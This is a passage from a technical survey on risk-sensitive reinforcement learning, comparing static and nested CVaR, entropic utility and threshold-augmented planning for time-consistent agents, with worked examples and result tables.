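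The replacement rule produces a utility function. Take two reference scores, say 0 and 10. For each score x between them, let u(x) be the probability of getting 10 (and otherwise 0) that the agent finds exactly as good as x. Replacing every score in a prospect with its equivalent chance of 10 turns the whole prospect into a single chance of 10, with a probability equal to the average of u. The agent therefore prefers the prospect with the higher average. Beiglböck and colleagues complete this step with a theorem on averages that Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti proved around 1930.

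The bonus condition then determines the shape of u. If adding m points to every outcome never changes a ranking, u(x + m) must equal a(m)u(x) + b(m), which is u stretched and shifted. Adding m points and then n points is the same as adding m + n, so a(m + n) = a(m)a(n). Either a is always 1, which makes u a straight line, or a is exponential, which makes u exponential too. The worst-case criterion is a separate limit in which the agent considers only the lowest outcome.

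Without law invariance, many more measures are time-consistent, including nested CVaR, whose value depends on when the agent learns about a bet.

### Whether points already earned count

The first of these theorems allows any increasing utility function, but the second allows only linear and exponential ones. The difference matters when an agent pauses halfway through an episode, because it could then evaluate either the whole final score or only the part it can still earn.

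Suppose an agent maximizes the expected utility of its whole final score. By the law of iterated expectations, the expected utility of a plan at the start is the probability-weighted average of its expected utilities in the situations that can arise next. Improving the plan in one situation raises this average without affecting the others. Whatever the utility function, the best plan therefore contains the best continuation in every situation that has positive probability, so the agent has no reason to change the plan when it reaches one of them.

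Suppose an agent with square-root utility is sure to earn 16 points in the first half of an episode. In the second half, it can choose either 9 more points for certain or a 50% chance of 33 more.

| What the agent evaluates | Sure 9 more | Gamble on 33 or 0 more |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score | √25 = 5 | ½√49 + ½√16 = 5.5 |
| Return-to-go only | √9 = 3 | ½√33 + ½√0 ≈ 2.87 |

At the start the agent plans to gamble. If it later looks only at its return-to-go, it takes the sure 9 instead. Nothing uncertain has happened in the meantime, so neither bad luck nor new information explains the change. By the agent's original standard, the gamble was as good as a sure total of 30.25, and the agent has given it up for a total of 25.

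Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the usual measure of an agent's caution at a score x, the Arrow–Pratt coefficient −u″(x)/u′(x). For square-root utility it is 1/(2x), so the agent becomes less cautious as its score rises, and leaving out the 16 points makes it more cautious.

For exponential utility the coefficient is β everywhere. If the agent has already earned w points, exp(−β(w + X)) equals exp(−βw) × exp(−βX), so those points multiply the figures for every option by the same number. At β = 0.1, an agent that counts the 16 points it has already earned values the sure option at 25 and the gamble at about 22.57. If it doesn't count them, the values are 9 and about 6.57, so it takes the sure option either way. The bonus condition in Kupper and Schachermayer's second theorem has the same effect, because points already earned are a sure bonus.

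Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, reach the same family by studying which criteria a planner can optimize exactly by working backwards from the last step. For each state, the planner chooses the action whose return-to-go scores best on the criterion, then passes the full distribution of that return to the step before. Among continuous criteria, this procedure finds the plan that scores best from the start in every possible problem only for the mean, the exponential utilities, and any criterion that ranks prospects as one of these does.

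Their proof uses two conditions. First, mixing two prospects with the same third one must not reverse their ranking. Together with continuity, this leaves only expected utilities. Second, adding the same amount to two prospects must not reverse their ranking, which leaves only expected utilities with linear or exponential utility functions. Marthe and colleagues relate the mixing condition to the other states the agent might have reached, and the adding condition to the reward it has already accumulated. Quantiles are not continuous in the required sense, but they fail too, because they violate the mixing condition.

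The result also limits what distributional reinforcement learning can do. These methods learn the whole distribution of returns, not only its mean. Marthe and colleagues' planner has the exact distribution at every state and still fails on criteria such as CVaR, because it does not have the score so far.

The remedy is again to add that score to the state. Marthe and colleagues credit the idea to Bäuerle and co-authors and say that the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) also discusses this work, in which Bäuerle and Rieder (2014) optimized expected utility for any continuous, increasing utility function.

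If a single verdict at the end doesn't split into points for each step, the agent must predict the final score from everything that has happened so far, so its prediction includes the past. Such an agent could use any utility function without reversing. This is an inference from the theorems, and it assumes that the agent evaluates the whole trajectory. An agent that receives step rewards and learns to predict only the remaining ones is in the position that Marthe and colleagues describe.

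Unlike exponential utility, square-root utility also depends on the zero point of the scores, which human comparisons don't determine. A reward model that added 16 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. In the example above, the agent would then gamble instead of taking the sure 9 before it has accumulated any score.

### When β changes along the way

An entropic agent avoids reversals only if β stays the same. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) studies versions in which β depends on the time and on the information received, and proves time consistency when β is constant. In the database example, an agent that plans with β = 0.1 and re-evaluates with β = 0.2 first intends to gamble and then takes the sure 4.

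Discounting can cause such a mismatch without anyone intending it. Many reinforcement learning methods multiply later rewards by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a point earned ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today. An agent that starts with β = 0.1 and measures its return-to-go afresh from step ten must lower β to about 0.035 to rank its options as before. If it keeps 0.1, it becomes more cautious than it planned to be. Marthe and colleagues note that their result therefore doesn't carry over to discounted problems. They cite a 1987 method by Chung and Sobel that adjusts the utility function at each step, which makes the policy depend on the time as well as the state.

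### Choosing later criteria to suit the plan

So far, the agent's later evaluations have had to fit its initial ranking of every prospect. Shapiro and Li require only that the later criteria keep one given policy optimal. Their theorem assumes the mild condition that no alternative is uniformly better, meaning that for every alternative policy and every state, the given policy must have a positive probability of doing at least as well.

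The construction evaluates each alternative on an event of this kind. It measures everything relative to the given policy, so that policy's value is always zero, and it uses the comparison least favourable to the alternative. No alternative can then have a higher value than the given policy.

On the bad branch of the database example, suppose that whether reconstruction would succeed is already a fact, but one the agent doesn't know. If the criterion counts only the case in which it would succeed, gambling is better, because it scores 9 and the sure option scores 4. If the criterion counts only the case in which it would fail, the sure option is better, because gambling scores 1. Each plan is therefore time-consistent under a criterion chosen to support it. The theorem excludes only plans that are worse in every case, such as handing in an empty report for a score of 0.

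Shapiro and Li point out that their criteria depend on the policy and are not law invariant. The two halves of the gamble are equally likely, yet the criterion gives weight to only one, and which one depends on the policy it has to support. This doesn't contradict Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, which concerns a single family of evaluations that must work for every prospect at once.

Pflug and Pichler's adjusted CVaR levels also depend on the plan, but they reproduce the CVaR that the agent calculated at the start, so continuing with the plan still serves the original aim. Shapiro and Li's criteria don't guarantee this, because they can make a plan consistent even if it was a poor choice by the original standard. An example is the plan to take the sure 4, which was a poor choice for the agent with CVaR at level 0.5.

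The criteria that matter for a trained agent are the ones it will apply partway through a trajectory. A developer can't identify them by finding a set of criteria that makes the agent's behaviour look consistent, because such a set exists for almost any plan.

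## Applying caution at every step: nested risk measures

With a nested risk measure, a developer fixes the later criteria first and derives the value at the start from them, rather than looking for later criteria that suit a plan. This prevents reversals, but except in the entropic case, the agent no longer optimizes the risk of the final score itself.

### Working backwards from the end

The calculation begins with the last step.

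1. Once the episode is over, its value is the final score.
2. One step before the end, each available action leads to a distribution of final scores. The agent applies a risk measure to each distribution and picks the action with the highest result, which becomes the value of its current situation.
3. Another step earlier, each action leads to a distribution of the values from step 2. The agent applies a risk measure to those values, picks the best action again, and continues back to the start.

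In symbols, V_T = X and

V_t = max over actions a of ρ_t(V_{t+1} | history, a),

where ρ_t is the one-step risk measure for time t. Jiang and Powell (2017), in *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures*, read such a value as the certainty equivalent of everything still to come. If points arrive during the episode, the agent adds each step's reward to the next value before applying ρ_t.

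Time consistency then follows almost immediately. Suppose prospect A will be worth at least as much as prospect B in every situation that can arise next. The agent gets today's values by applying the same ρ_t to those future values, and a risk measure never gives a lower result for higher values. So A is worth at least as much as B today. The recursion also picks the best action in situations that don't affect the starting value, so it never selects one of the tied plans that the agent would later abandon.

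Riedel (2004) developed dynamic versions of coherent risk measures, and Ruszczyński (2010) applied nested measures to Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes. Ruszczyński also proved a converse, that under mild conditions every time-consistent measure is a chain of one-step measures. Beiglböck and colleagues give a short argument for this. If any prospect is replaced with the value the agent will assign it tomorrow, the agent will find the two equally good tomorrow, so a consistent agent must find them equally good today. Today's value can therefore depend on the prospect only through tomorrow's value.

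### The database example again

An agent that applies CVaR at level 0.5 at every step first evaluates the bad branch, where the database is down. There, the gamble on 9 or 1 is worth 1 and the short report is worth 4, so the agent chooses the short report. The coin flip then gives 10 or 4, and the worse half is 4. The agent starts with a plan worth 4 and carries it out, but it gives up the plan to gamble, which has a CVaR of 5 when the agent applies the measure once to the final score.

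An agent that reapplies CVaR to its remaining options also ends up handing in the short report, but it doesn't predict this beforehand. Suppose a supervisor offers this agent and the nested agent a sure 4.5 to skip the task. The nested agent values the task at 4, so it accepts. The other agent refuses because it expects to gamble and so values the task at 5, but it later hands in the short report instead.

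A nested agent would gamble on the bad branch only with a one-step level above 0.8. Alternatively, the developer could keep level 0.5 for the coin flip and use the plain mean afterwards. The bad branch and the whole task would then both be worth 5. This matches the static value, but only because the developer already knew that the bad branch makes up the whole tail.

### Caution adds up over the steps

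Suppose an episode consists of many small tasks, each of which adds 1 point or nothing with equal probability.

| | 100 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50 | 5,000 |
| CVaR of the final score, α = 0.5 | 46.0 | 4,960 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.9 | 44.4 | 4,444 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1, static or nested | 48.8 | 4,875 |

Good and bad luck largely cancel over a long episode, so even the worse half of the totals is close to the mean. A nested agent doesn't benefit from this because it makes a deduction for every task. At level 0.5 it counts each task as a failure, and it would give up all 10,000 tasks for a sure score of 1. Even at the mild-looking level of 0.9, its deductions add up to more than a single deduction from the total at level 0.5.

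The entropic deduction also grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so this growth can occur without nesting. But an entropic agent gets the same value whether it applies the measure once or after every task, whereas the same CVaR level represents a different degree of caution in each case.

The build-up of caution has a limit. CVaR at level α can multiply the weight of an outcome by at most 1/α, so nesting it over T steps can multiply the weight by at most 1/α^T. Static CVaR at level α^T has the same limit, and a nested value is therefore never lower than the average over the worst fraction α^T of final scores. For ten steps at level 0.5, that fraction is one in 1,024.

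### When the agent finds out

The value can also change when the scores and their probabilities stay the same. Suppose the final score is 0, 2, 4 or 6, each with probability 1/4. If the agent learns the score in a single step, the worse half of the outcomes is 0 and 2, so the CVaR at level 0.5 is their average, 1.

Now suppose two successive coin flips determine the score. The first selects a pair of scores, either 0 and 2 or 4 and 6, and the second picks one score from that pair. Before the second flip, the agent values the pairs at 0 and 4. Before the first, it again counts only the worse half, so it values the whole prospect at 0. Pairing the scores differently gives the same value, because one pair always contains the 0. Rigter uses an example with the same structure to show that nesting compounds the risk of poor outcomes.

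An agent with this criterion would give up reward to avoid information. If it could learn nothing until both flips were over, the prospect would be worth 1 again, so it would give up almost a point to avoid hearing the first result, even though that result can't hurt it. The value also depends on how the developer divides the episode into steps. For a language model, a step could be a word fragment, a tool call or a complete turn, and the choice could change the agent's behaviour on the same task.

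The value is lower in this example because the uncertainty is spread over two steps. Resolving all of it at the second step instead of the first makes no difference if the agent uses the same risk measure at both. For example, a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing is worth 6 at level 0.5, whichever step settles it. If the agent used level 0.5 for the first step and 0.25 for the second, the bet would be worth 6 if the first step settled it and 2 if the second did.

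### Adapted law invariance

Nested measures generally violate law invariance, and few measures outside the entropic family are both law invariant and time consistent. Beiglböck and colleagues argue that law invariance is too strict when information arrives over time. They propose a weaker condition, adapted law invariance, which requires equal values only for prospects that match both in their final scores and in how the agent learns about them.

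The two versions of the 0, 2, 4, 6 prospect have the same law but different adapted laws. In the two-flip version, the agent passes through a stage where it faces an even gamble, either between 0 and 2 or between 4 and 6. The single-step version has no such stage. The formal definition of the adapted law starts with the distribution of the final score as the agent will see it just before the end. At an earlier point, the agent is uncertain which distribution it will see, so that distribution has a distribution of its own. The definition repeats this step back to the start.

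Their main theorem is that a time-consistent measure is adapted law invariant if and only if, at each time, the agent applies a single law-invariant risk measure to the distribution of the next step's values. The theorem assumes that any possible loss affects the measured risk, that the measure satisfies a continuity condition, and that new randomness enters at every step. If the measure is also coherent, each one-step measure must take the least favourable value from a set of mixtures of CVaRs at different levels.

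The one-step rule can change over time, but at any given time it must be the same on every branch. This follows from the swapping argument that starts the two-stage proof of the entropic theorem, which still works here because swapping equally likely branches leaves the adapted law unchanged. The proof then merges two successive lotteries into one, but adapted law invariance doesn't justify this step, so measures such as nested CVaR remain possible.

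The theorem supports the reply that a nested measure doesn't have to treat timing arbitrarily, since timing may be a legitimate part of the risk. Whether timing should count depends on who bears the consequences. An investor who must cover losses as they appear has good reason to care when bad news arrives. A person who grades a finished report usually doesn't, because the report is equally good whether the agent learned early or late that a source was unavailable. The case for counting timing is stronger if the grader also monitors the run and may stop it after a bad interim result.

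### How closely nesting can follow a static measure

Iancu and colleagues asked how much a nested measure can differ from a static one. Managers had told them that nested assessments could be "overly conservative". That is often true, but it isn't a general rule. In one of their examples, four branches are equally likely, and each leads to four equally likely results. Converted from costs, with a particular choice of numbers, it gives these values at level 3/4:

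| Prospect | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Two branches always give 0; two give 0, 0, 9 or 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Three branches give 0, 0, 0 or 9; one always gives 9 | 2.25 | 0 |

In the first prospect, the nested agent is less cautious than the static one. The 9s make up exactly a quarter of all results, so the static measure leaves them all out. The nested measure leaves out only a quarter of the results within each branch, so one 9 still counts in each of the two better branches.

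A developer might therefore want a nested measure that is guaranteed to be at least as cautious as static CVaR for every prospect. Using the worst case for the last step and CVaR for the first is enough in a two-step problem, but the opposite order is not. Iancu and colleagues also identify the least cautious coherent measure that is time-consistent and gives this guarantee. Its level depends on the probability p of reaching the current situation:

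- if p is at most 1 − α, use the worst case;
- otherwise, use CVaR at level (p − 1 + α)/p.

The static measure ignores the best 1 − α of all outcomes. The rule has to be cautious enough for a prospect in which all of those outcomes lie in the agent's current branch. With α = 0.95 and a series of fair coin flips, the level is 0.2 after four flips, but after five only the worst case counts. With α = 0.05, the agent must switch to the worst case in any branch that had a probability of 0.95 or less. Because the level varies between branches with different probabilities, the rule can also fall outside the class that Beiglböck and colleagues describe.

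Iancu and colleagues compare nested and static risk measures on losses that are never negative, such as points lost from a perfect score. If both use CVaR at level α, the nested loss over T steps can be up to 1/α^(T−1) times the static one. Suppose an agent scores 10 unless ten fair coin flips all come up tails, in which case it scores 0. At level 0.5, the static value is about 9.98, a loss of about 0.02, while the nested value is 0, a loss of 10, which is 512 times as large.

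Milder one-step levels can bring the measures closer together. Suppose there are two steps, each with ten equally likely developments, and the static level is 0.05. A nested CVaR that is always at least as cautious as the static one has to use the worst case at both steps, and its loss can be five times the static loss. If the developer accepts a nested measure that is never more cautious than the static one, the best level is √0.05, or about 0.22, at each step. The static loss is then at most about 2.24 times the nested loss. For CVaR over two steps, the less cautious nested measure always gives the tighter approximation, but the factor becomes harder to compute as the number of steps grows. For general risk measures, computing such factors is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

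Another remedy, recommended by Jiang and Powell, is to mix CVaR with the mean at every step so that the tail doesn't completely determine the policy. With 80% mean and 20% CVaR at level 0.5, the ten-flip prospect is worth about 9.94 instead of 0. In the database example, the gamble on the bad branch is worth 4.2, so the agent takes it. The agent also prefers that plan at the start, by 6.52 to 6.40.

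### Static and nested agents on the same task

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* compares trained agents that each sell a one-year option on a basket of four US bank stocks for about $12, then trade the stocks on each of 252 days to limit their losses. Trades cost 0.1% of their value. The researchers fitted their price simulator to ten years of market data and tested the agents on 10,000 simulated price paths.

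The static agent learned to improve the CVaR of its final profit. The nested agents applied CVaR day by day. The researchers trained six nested agents at each level, using different functions to estimate the risk. The table gives the results in dollars for agents trained at α = 0.05. The last three rows give results for the same agents on options with shorter lives.

| | Static agent | Six nested agents |
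|---|---|---|
| Average profit, one-year option | 0.22 | −1.13 to −1.09 |
| Standard deviation, one-year option | 2.6 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Average of worst 5%, one-year option | −4.16 | −5.37 to −4.84 |
| Average of worst 5%, ten months | −4.16 | −4.84 to −4.34 |
| Average of worst 5%, six months | −4.35 | −3.98 to −3.64 |
| Average of worst 5%, two months | −4.63 | −3.68 to −3.58 |

On the full-length task, the static agent has a higher average and a better tail. It holds more stock, which tends to gain value over a year, and uses the expected gain as a buffer against a final shortfall, but its results vary more along the way. The nested agents avoid the extra stock because it adds risk each day. They do better on options of six months or less, where the static agent has less time to build its buffer.

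The static agent also had better tail outcomes at α = 0.075 and α = 0.025. At α = 0.01, four of the six nested agents beat it on its own criterion. The researchers suggest that training suffered because so few simulated paths fall in the worst 1%. A theoretically better objective may therefore lose its advantage if the outcomes it depends on are rare in training.

The comparison is limited evidence about the two criteria. It covers one simulated task, and the shorter options are fresh tasks, not the second halves of one-year runs that had already gone well or badly. The agents also do not observe the cash they have accumulated. The best policy for static CVaR would generally use this information, so the static results may understate what that criterion can achieve.

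The nested values are a poor guide to the money at stake. Excluding the $12 premium, the static agent loses about $16 on average in its worst 5% of results. For one nested agent trained at the same level, the nested value was a loss of $137 by the agent's own estimate and $150 by a separate method, although the basket starts at about $100. Across the six agents, the nested loss was 6.6 to 8.4 times the static agent's loss at α = 0.05, and 10 to 19 times at α = 0.01.

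### Arguments for and against nesting

Nesting makes planning much easier. If the current state contains everything relevant to the future, the agent can choose the best action from that state and the time alone, without remembering how it got there. Standard methods that work backwards through the steps then need only a different one-step calculation. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (Coache and Jaimungal, 2022) develops a version that uses neural networks and learns from experience without a model of the environment, and applies it to trading, hedging options and steering a robot around obstacles.

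A nested agent is also easier to predict and supervise. Its original plan remains the best one by its own criterion later in the run, and someone who inspects it halfway through can work out what it will do without reconstructing its past. An agent that uses nested CVaR treats a position the same way however it got there, so earlier losses don't make it bolder, whereas bad luck does make the precommitted agent bolder in Gagne and Dayan's grid world. For a system that can do serious damage during a run, or that someone may have to interrupt, this predictability could matter more than a few points of final score.

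However, a developer can rarely say what goal a nested criterion represents. "Make the worst 5% of episodes as good as possible" is a goal that people can discuss and check against a record of finished episodes. A level of 0.05 at each of 200 steps has no comparable meaning, and Iancu and colleagues note that even a nested measure built from one familiar risk measure has no direct relation to the original. The developer must also choose the steps and the one-step rules, and comparing finished trajectories may not show which choice is right.

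Too much caution can also be a failure. An agent that values 10,000 tasks at 0 will turn down almost any long task, even one that would very probably go well. Using a larger α or giving the mean some weight reduces the problem, but the right adjustment depends on the number of steps and how the risks are spread over them. A developer who has to keep adjusting α until the finished episodes look right is still judging the agent by the final score.

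## Carrying a running threshold: how a policy can keep to the original plan

A developer who cares about the worst finished episodes can use static CVaR and still get an agent that keeps to its plan. *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) showed that the agent needs to track one extra number, which it updates as rewards arrive.

### From a risk measure to a shortfall

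CVaR is the maximum of b − E[(b − X)+]/α over all thresholds b. To find the policy with the highest CVaR, a planner therefore maximizes this expression over both policies and thresholds, which can be done in either order. The planner can fix b, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall E[(b − X)+], and then compare the resulting values of the full expression across different b.

With b fixed, this is an expected-utility problem. A final score of x has utility −(b − x)+, so each point below b lowers utility by one and points above b add nothing. The agent will therefore keep to its plan, as long as it knows what it has already earned. Bäuerle and Ott track this by adding b to the state. After each reward r, the agent replaces b with b − r, or with (b − r)/γ if rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step. Any positive amount left at the end is the shortfall.

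The planner works backwards from the last step and finds the action with the smallest expected shortfall for every pair of state and threshold. It then chooses the initial threshold b. Bäuerle and Ott prove that no policy, even one that uses the complete history, does better than the best policy that chooses each action from the current state and threshold. For endless episodes with discounting, they show that the same rule can apply at every step.

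In the database example at α = 0.5, suppose the agent starts with a threshold of b = 10. The whole score arrives at the end, so the threshold is still 10 when the agent finds the database down. The gamble on 9 or 1 then falls short by 5 on average, and the sure 4 falls short by 6, so the agent gambles, as it planned. Half of all episodes reach this branch, so the expected shortfall at the start is 2.5 and the plan's static CVaR is 10 − 2.5/0.5 = 5.

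| Initial b | Gamble's expected shortfall on the bad branch | Sure option's shortfall | Choice | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0 | Sure 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 2 | Sure 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 4 | Gamble | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 6 | Gamble | 5 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | Gamble | 3 |

Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 of these points for an introduction it writes before the outage. Its threshold falls to 9, and its remaining options are a sure 3 or a gamble on 8 or 0. The expected shortfalls are still 6 for the sure option and 5 for the gamble.

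The threshold also encodes what the agent needs to know about the other branch. If the good branch paid 2 instead of 10, the best initial thresholds would lie between 2 and 4. An agent that carried one of them into the bad branch would take the sure 4, which would be the right plan in that case.

Finding the best b can take a lot of work. The value in the last column is 4 for every b from 4 to 7 and then rises to 5, so a search that started at b = 5 and tried only small changes would find no improvement. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the function can be irregular like this in general, and that evaluating it at a single b requires solving a complete planning problem. But the function can't change abruptly, so a sufficiently fine search will get close to the best value.

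They try the method on a gambler who starts with 5 units, plays five games with an 80% chance of winning each, and decides before each game how much to stake. The table shows the average final capital over the worst fraction α of 100,000 simulated runs.

| Policy planned for | α = 0.88 | α = 0.51 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.88 | 36.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0.51 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.67 | 0 |
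| α = 0.25 | 9.23 | 8.68 | 7.36 | 0 |
| α = 0.025 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each policy is the best of the four at its own level. The first bets everything each time and ends with 160 or nothing, and the last never bets.

### What the agent has to remember

The plan that looked inconsistent is therefore an ordinary optimal policy for an agent that remembers its threshold. Remembering it includes not choosing it again. If the agent in the database example picked a new b after the outage, using α = 0.5 and only the outcomes still possible, it would pick 4 and hand in the short report. (Whether a trained agent keeps its threshold is a separate matter.)

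Bäuerle and Ott suggest that a decision maker could express its caution by choosing b instead of α. An agent that aims to minimize its average shortfall below a threshold of 10 can do so on the bad branch without considering what would have happened on the good one. This weakens the objection that a consistent CVaR agent must let outcomes that can no longer happen influence its choices, because those outcomes matter only when someone sets b. The disadvantage is that b depends on the task. A threshold of 10 may be demanding for one report and trivial for another, whereas "the worst half of episodes" means the same for both.

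Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz generalize the technique to a family of criteria that includes CVaR and the entropic measure. The agent tracks its state, the score so far relative to a reference number, and the discount factor at the current step. For exponential utility, it can leave out the score but still needs the discount factor.

An example from Jaquette (1976) shows why. At every other step, an entropic agent with β = 1 chooses between an even chance of 0 or 4 and a safer gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward. The best plan is to take the safer gamble the first time and the riskier one every time after that. The agent switches because rewards at the second choice count for only a quarter as much as at the first, and an agent with exponential utility is less cautious about smaller stakes. Someone who saw only the state,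 which is the same at each choice, might wrongly conclude that the agent had changed its mind.

### When the score does not split into steps

The agent can subtract rewards from its threshold only if the final score is a sum of rewards. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, state this assumption explicitly for an agent that learns from comparisons of trajectories. In their model, each step's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner must estimate the weights. People compare every trajectory with the same reference trajectory. Since comparisons show only differences, Ni and Lai also subtract the reference's reward at each step, so the threshold measures how much the agent still has to gain relative to the reference.

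If a judge gives one verdict on the whole episode and that verdict doesn't split this way, there is nothing to subtract. The threshold stays at its initial value, and the rest of the state must instead contain everything in the history that could affect the verdict. In general, this is the whole history. The backward calculation still works, with histories in place of states.

The calculation becomes much larger. If ten different things can happen at each step, a 20-step episode has 10²⁰ possible histories. By comparison, a score in whole points from 0 to 100 requires only 101 thresholds per state. A short summary of the history is enough if the developer knows what the judge cares about. For example, if a grader marks the conclusion and takes off three points if the agent sent any rude e-mails, the agent only needs to remember whether it has sent one. But people often use whole-episode judgments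 because they can't write down what matters.

A language-model agent that keeps a full transcript of its run may have the necessary history. But it won't have b unless someone writes b in the transcript or the agent can work it out again from the original task. This is an inference from the theory, and these researchers did not test it.

### Carrying the risk level instead

A rival method keeps track of the risk level rather than the threshold. Pflug and Pichler had shown how the level must change from branch to branch, and in 2015 Chow and co-authors turned their formula into a planning method. For each state and each level between 0 and 1, a planner again works backwards to find the action with the best value. Levels have the same range in every task, while the range of thresholds depends on the scores. Chow and co-authors also hoped to find one policy optimal for every starting level.

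In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved that Chow and co-authors' method can give a wrong value and a poor policy, however finely the planner divides the levels. Pflug and Pichler's formula finds the least favourable weights for a given policy, so the planner should find the weights for each policy first and then compare the policies' values. Chow and co-authors' planner instead chooses the best action separately for each level and then finds the least favourable weights. This exchanges a maximum and a minimum, which can raise the value above what any real policy achieves. The threshold method avoids this error because it exchanges only two maxima.

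A variant of the database example shows the failure. In this variant, the good branch scores 7, and the bad branch has a third option, a partial reconstruction that is equally likely to score 7 or 2. The first five rows below give the CVaR of each option on the bad branch alone.

| | Sure 4 | Full reconstruction, 9 or 1 | Partial reconstruction, 7 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
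| Level 0.75 | 4 | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| Level 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 3.88 |
| Level 0.9 | 4 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Level 1 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Whole plan from the start, α = 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Expected shortfall on the bad branch, b = 7 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

The best plan includes partial reconstruction, but that option isn't the best at any risk level, so the risk-level method never selects it. The method computes a value of 4.6 for the task, which no plan achieves, and returns a plan worth 4. An agent with a threshold of 7 finds partial reconstruction immediately.

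Godbout and Durand explain that the method goes wrong in such cases because no level is consistent with the action the method selects at that level. If the agent in this variant takes the sure 4, the worst half of its outcomes is the entire bad branch, so its level there should be 1, but at level 1 the method selects full reconstruction. If the agent instead chooses full reconstruction, the worst half consists of the 1s and some of the 7s, so the level should be 0.5, where the method selects the sure 4. They prove that the method's value for a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, and that the two are equal exactly when a consistent assignment of levels exists.

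If the actions don't depend on the level, a consistent assignment always exists, so the method works for evaluating a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why other researchers missed the error. They list several papers whose claims of optimality the error undermines, along with an application to motion planning for automated vehicles. A similar method does work for value-at-risk, the score at the edge of the bad tail, because its formula has no minimum over weights.

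Godbout and Durand also show that a single deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the current level can't always be optimal for every starting level. In a version of Hau and colleagues' counterexample, an agent reaches the same state with the same level, 0.5, whether its starting level was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, but the best action there is different in each case. Such a policy takes the same action in all three cases, so it can't be optimal for all of them. A better algorithm can't remove this limit, because it applies to every policy of this kind.

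A planner that has solved the shortfall problem for every threshold can find a policy for any risk level α, because it uses α only in the last step, to choose the initial threshold b. Godbout and Durand instead recommend training a separate policy for each risk level, as they say threshold methods do.

It is still an open question whether the risk-level method can be repaired for one chosen starting level. Godbout and Durand ask whether every history-dependent policy has some version with consistent levels, and whether an inflated value can be detected without evaluating the policy separately. They still find levels appealing in practice because their range is fixed.

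### Mixing several levels

CVaR at a single level doesn't depend on how outcomes above the tail are distributed. A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, such as half the mean plus half the CVaR at level 0.2. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) presents an algorithm that optimizes such measures for the final score. Each CVaR in the average has its own threshold, and the thresholds together define a concave utility function. The algorithm alternates between finding a good policy for the current utility function and recalculating the thresholds from the distribution of scores that this policy produces. The agent's state includes its accumulated reward and the current discount factor.

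Moghimi and Ku prove that, if each policy step finds an optimum, the value never falls from one round to the next. They don't prove that the value reaches the best possible level, and the database example shows how the algorithm could stop early. Suppose that α = 0.45 and the algorithm starts with the plan to take the sure 4. The 45% quantile of the scores is 4, so b = 4. The sure option then has no shortfall, and the algorithm keeps it, although gambling would raise the CVaR from 4 to about 4.56. For a single CVaR, a planner can avoid this by trying every b. Moghimi and Ku consider that the same search would take too much computation when there are many thresholds.

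Once training is over, they use Pflug and Pichler's formula to describe how cautious the agent is at each point. This is a legitimate use, because the policy is already fixed. The new level for each CVaR is, apart from a correction for ties, the share of the outcomes still possible that lies below the running threshold. In one of their examples, the agent starts with 70% weight on CVaR at level 0.4 and 30% on CVaR at level 0.8. A first random event leads to one of two states:

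| | First CVaR | Second CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | level 0.4, weight 70% | level 0.8, weight 30% |
| In the state with probability 0.6 | level 0.5, weight 73% | level 0.87, weight 27% |
| In the state with probability 0.4 | level 0.25, weight 62.5% | level 0.7, weight 37.5% |

The agent should be less cautious in the first state and more cautious in the second. Someone supervising the run could use these figures to tell a planned change in caution from an unplanned one.

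Moghimi and Ku tested the algorithm on trading tasks and on Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a simulated spacecraft, in this case in gusty wind. The table gives average results for four of the landing agents.

| Training criterion | Mean score | CVaR at level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| CVaR at 0.2, applied afresh in each state | 18.5 | −18.8 |
| CVaR at 0.2 of the final score | 22.3 | −13.5 |
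| Half mean, half CVaR at 0.2 of the final score | 31.7 | −2.9 |

The last agent had a better tail than the one trained only on the tail. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to "blindness to success", meaning that CVaR training ignores successful runs, so the agent learns less from the same experience. The evidence is weak, because the tail results had standard deviations of roughly 15 to 32 points across training runs. Another algorithm for static CVaR, which also carries a threshold, reached only −19.1. In one of the trading tasks, the agent that applied level 0.2 afresh in each state had a slightly better tail (−0.17) than the one Moghimi and Ku trained on the static measure (−0.21). An agent that carries the right information can follow the best plan, but it still has to learn that plan.

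### Rewarding each reduction in the shortfall

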